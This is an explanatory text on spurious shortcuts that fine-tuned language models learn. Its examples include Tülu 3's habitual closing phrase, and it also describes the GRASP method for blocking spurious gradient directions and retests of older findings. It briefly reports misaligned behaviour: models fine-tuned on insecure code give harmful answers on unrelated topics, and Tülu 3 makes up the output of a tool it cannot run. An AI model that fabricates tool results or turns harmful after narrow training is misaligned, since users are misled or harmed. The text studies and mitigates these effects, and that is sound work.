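Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that the research institute Ai2 fine-tuned on public data, learned a shortcut that nobody deliberately put in its training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues found in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) that the model tends to end its solutions to two-part math questions with "I hope it is correct". When the parts are labeled "1." and "2.", its answer contains the phrase 93 percent of the time. The pattern appears in more than 100,000 of the model's roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples.

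To test whether these examples caused the habit, Murray and colleagues fine-tuned a series of models on different mixtures of them, leaving the phrase in some examples and deleting it from others. Models fine-tuned on no examples with the phrase never used it, so the habit did not come from pretraining. The other models used the phrase less often as the researchers removed examples with it or added examples without it. They conclude that the model learns a probability of using the phrase.

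If nothing else in the question predicts the phrase, the best probability to assign it is the share of examples that contain it, as with "the" after "Madrid is located in". The table applies this to an invented set of 100,000 two-part questions, 93 percent of which have the phrase in their answers.

| Change to the data | Examples with the phrase | Examples without it | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
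| None | 93,000 | 7,000 | 93% |
| Add 86,000 examples without the phrase | 93,000 | 93,000 | 50% |
| Add 830,000 examples without the phrase | 93,000 | 837,000 | 10% |
| Delete the phrase everywhere | 0 | 100,000 | 0% |

Adding contrary examples weakens the habit, but bringing it down to 10 percent would take nearly another full dataset. Deleting the phrase works better, but only if the developer knows about it. As in the grammar experiments with targeted text, the researchers mixed in the contrary examples from the start, so the results show how well the examples prevent the habit, not whether they remove it once the model has learned it.

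Contrary data can be more effective when the model can distinguish the two kinds of example. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the premise of a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding examples that accept true claims reduced these errors, and the model still rejected over 90 percent of false claims. A model can fit both sets of examples by using facts about who invented what, but nothing in a two-part math question indicates whether the phrase should follow.

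### Whether later stages of fine-tuning remove such habits

After learning from example answers, Tülu 3 went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Murray and colleagues followed three other habits through these stages in the 8-billion-parameter model, including a tendency to give very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The habits grew stronger in some cases and weaker in others, but generally did not disappear.

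Tülu 3 kept one spurious dependency through later training even though it led to wrong answers. In one of the model's math datasets, 23 percent of the questions contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the other math datasets. Most of the answers in that dataset use sympy, a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes makes up the tool's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other math questions without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50 percent more often and its accuracy fell. The effect remained after reinforcement learning on math problems, which rewards correct answers, perhaps because those problems seldom triggered the dependency and so may have provided little signal to correct it.

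The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were trained on the same example answers. All of them learned the three habits that Murray and colleagues compared across sizes, though the smallest model did so most consistently.

A longer prompt can hide a habit the model still has. Tülu 3 denied true inventions less often when other conversations came before the question, even when those conversations showed the model rejecting claims. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model learned the habit for short questions without context, so a test with long prompts could underestimate it.

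### Blocking a spurious direction

Editing the data requires knowing what to look for. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRASP, a method that searches the weights for the shortcut instead. GRASP applies to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction ΔW to add to it.

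The method assumes that the gradient from each training example is the sum of a spurious part and a task part, with three further conditions:

- **The spurious part is coherent.** It has the same direction in every example and differs only in strength. In the simplest case, this direction is a single matrix uvᵀ, with input direction v and output direction u.
- **The task is complex.** Its average gradient is spread about equally over r directions.
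- **The association is surprising.** The pretrained model did not expect it, so the spurious part has a larger average strength, s, than the size of the average task gradient, m.

Under these conditions, the strongest part of ΔW should be the spurious one. GRASP finds it with the singular value decomposition, which LASER also uses. If u₁ and v₁ are the output and input directions of the strongest part, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that

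|u₁ᵀu| · |v₁ᵀv| ≥ 1 − 2m/(s√r) − noise

The left side is 1 when the method finds the exact direction. The noise term shrinks with more training examples, but the middle term does not. If the spurious part is five times as strong as the task part and the task has 16 directions, the left side is at least 0.9, ignoring the noise term. With only one task direction, this lower bound falls to 0.6.

The procedure has three steps:

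1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA.
2. Compute u₁ and v₁ for each ΔW, then discard the fine-tuned weights.
3. Fine-tune the pretrained model again, replacing each gradient g by g − (u₁ᵀg v₁) · u₁v₁ᵀ.

The subtraction prevents fine-tuning from learning along the spurious direction, but it doesn't remove what the pretrained model had already learned there. It is exact only for plain gradient descent, because Adam-type optimizers rescale the gradient after the subtraction. Still, in a check on one model, the average share of the weight change along the blocked direction fell from 0.72 to 0.015.

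Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on shortcuts that affect the overall character of a response. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. In the first two rows of the table, "unwanted behavior" means the share of coherent answers that a judge model rated as misaligned. In the third row, it means the probability of a right-leaning answer to political questions unrelated to finance.

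| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behavior, normal fine-tuning | Unwanted behavior, GRASP | Task score, normal fine-tuning | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

The insecure-code result is the strongest. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 39.9 percent on the task of writing vulnerable code, so GRASP kept about 97 percent of the improvement. The medical result rests on only about 22 answers (2.7 percent of 800). In the political test, the probability was 33.6 percent before fine-tuning, so GRASP prevented a little more than half of the shift. GRASP also led to better financial advice than normal fine-tuning did, but both made the advice worse than the original model's, which scored 1.69.

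Blocking a direction does not always prevent a model from learning a shortcut. As a comparison for GRASP, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a direction chosen from labeled examples of good and bad answers to the insecure-code model's test questions. The share of coherent answers that were misaligned was 0.6 percent after one pass through the training data and 3.3 percent after two. They think the model had found other directions for the same behavior. With GRASP, the share stayed at zero after two and three passes.

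The proof also indicates when GRASP should fail. If the task is narrow, the strongest part of ΔW may be the task itself, and blocking it would interfere with learning the task. If the pretrained model already predicts the association, fine-tuning produces only a small spurious gradient, which the task may hide. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend relying on the theorem only where there is a clear gap between the strongest singular values and the rest. In the medical and political experiments, the largest singular value was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times the second. A simple task could also produce a gap, so someone still has to inspect the strongest direction and judge whether it is spurious before blocking it.

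These conditions make it doubtful that the method would work on the other shortcuts in this section. Rating reviews is a fairly narrow task, and the phrase in Tülu 3 appears in only about a tenth of the fine-tuning examples, not all of them. The link between "is" and "about" would be even harder for the method to handle, because a pretrained model has already learned it.

### What retests show about current models

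Surface cues can still change the answers of much more capable models. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, whether 2+5=7 in many different wordings, 20 times each. It wrongly answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" all 20 times, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" In a similar case, it said a sum was wrong and then gave the same sum as the correct answer. Anthropic has not published the model's training data, so outside researchers can't trace this behavior to its source as they did for Tülu 3.

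In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if at most a fifth remained. By this measure, 44 percent had expired, 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent persisted and 6 percent had become stronger.

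One of the weakened findings is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction cannot recall it in the other. For example, a model that has read only "The leader of Mars is Zorgon" may fail to complete "Zorgon is the leader of". One reason is that training on the first sentence raises the probability of "Zorgon" after "The leader of Mars is", but nothing in the next-token loss directly rewards predicting "Mars" after "Zorgon".

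Several of the other findings also involve token statistics or surface cues.

| Finding | Result of the retest | Statistic or cue that may be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in arithmetic in bases other than ten | Expired | Base-ten sums are far more common in text |
| Errors in counting letters | Expired | A token can hide the letters it contains |
| Missing facts in the middle of long texts | Expired | Position in the text |
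| Preference for longer answers when judging | Weakened | Length |
| Uneven choice of "random" numbers | Strengthened | Some numbers are more probable than others |

Arithmetic in other bases comes closest to a shortcut as defined here. In base eight, 25 + 14 is 41, but a model that follows the usual base-ten pattern will answer 39. The uneven random numbers show that a statistical preference can persist, or even grow, as models become more capable. An expired finding can still hold for individual models, because the label is based on the trend across all models.

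These results show that behavior has changed, but not which stage of training changed it. The newer models differ from the older ones in their pretraining data, size and fine-tuning, and many work through a problem in writing before they answer. A model could still favor the base-ten answer at first and correct it in its written reasoning, which would be closer to suppressing the shortcut than removing it. Developers may also have trained newer models on the published test questions. Because researchers tend to publish striking failures, some of the original effects may have been unusually large.

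To find the stage responsible, researchers have to test the same model at several points in training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) does this for several behaviors, including the tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in a list. In one model, this bias began to vary more from question to question at the DPO stage. Averaging over all questions can hide such a change, because preferences for the first answer on some questions cancel preferences for the last answer on others.
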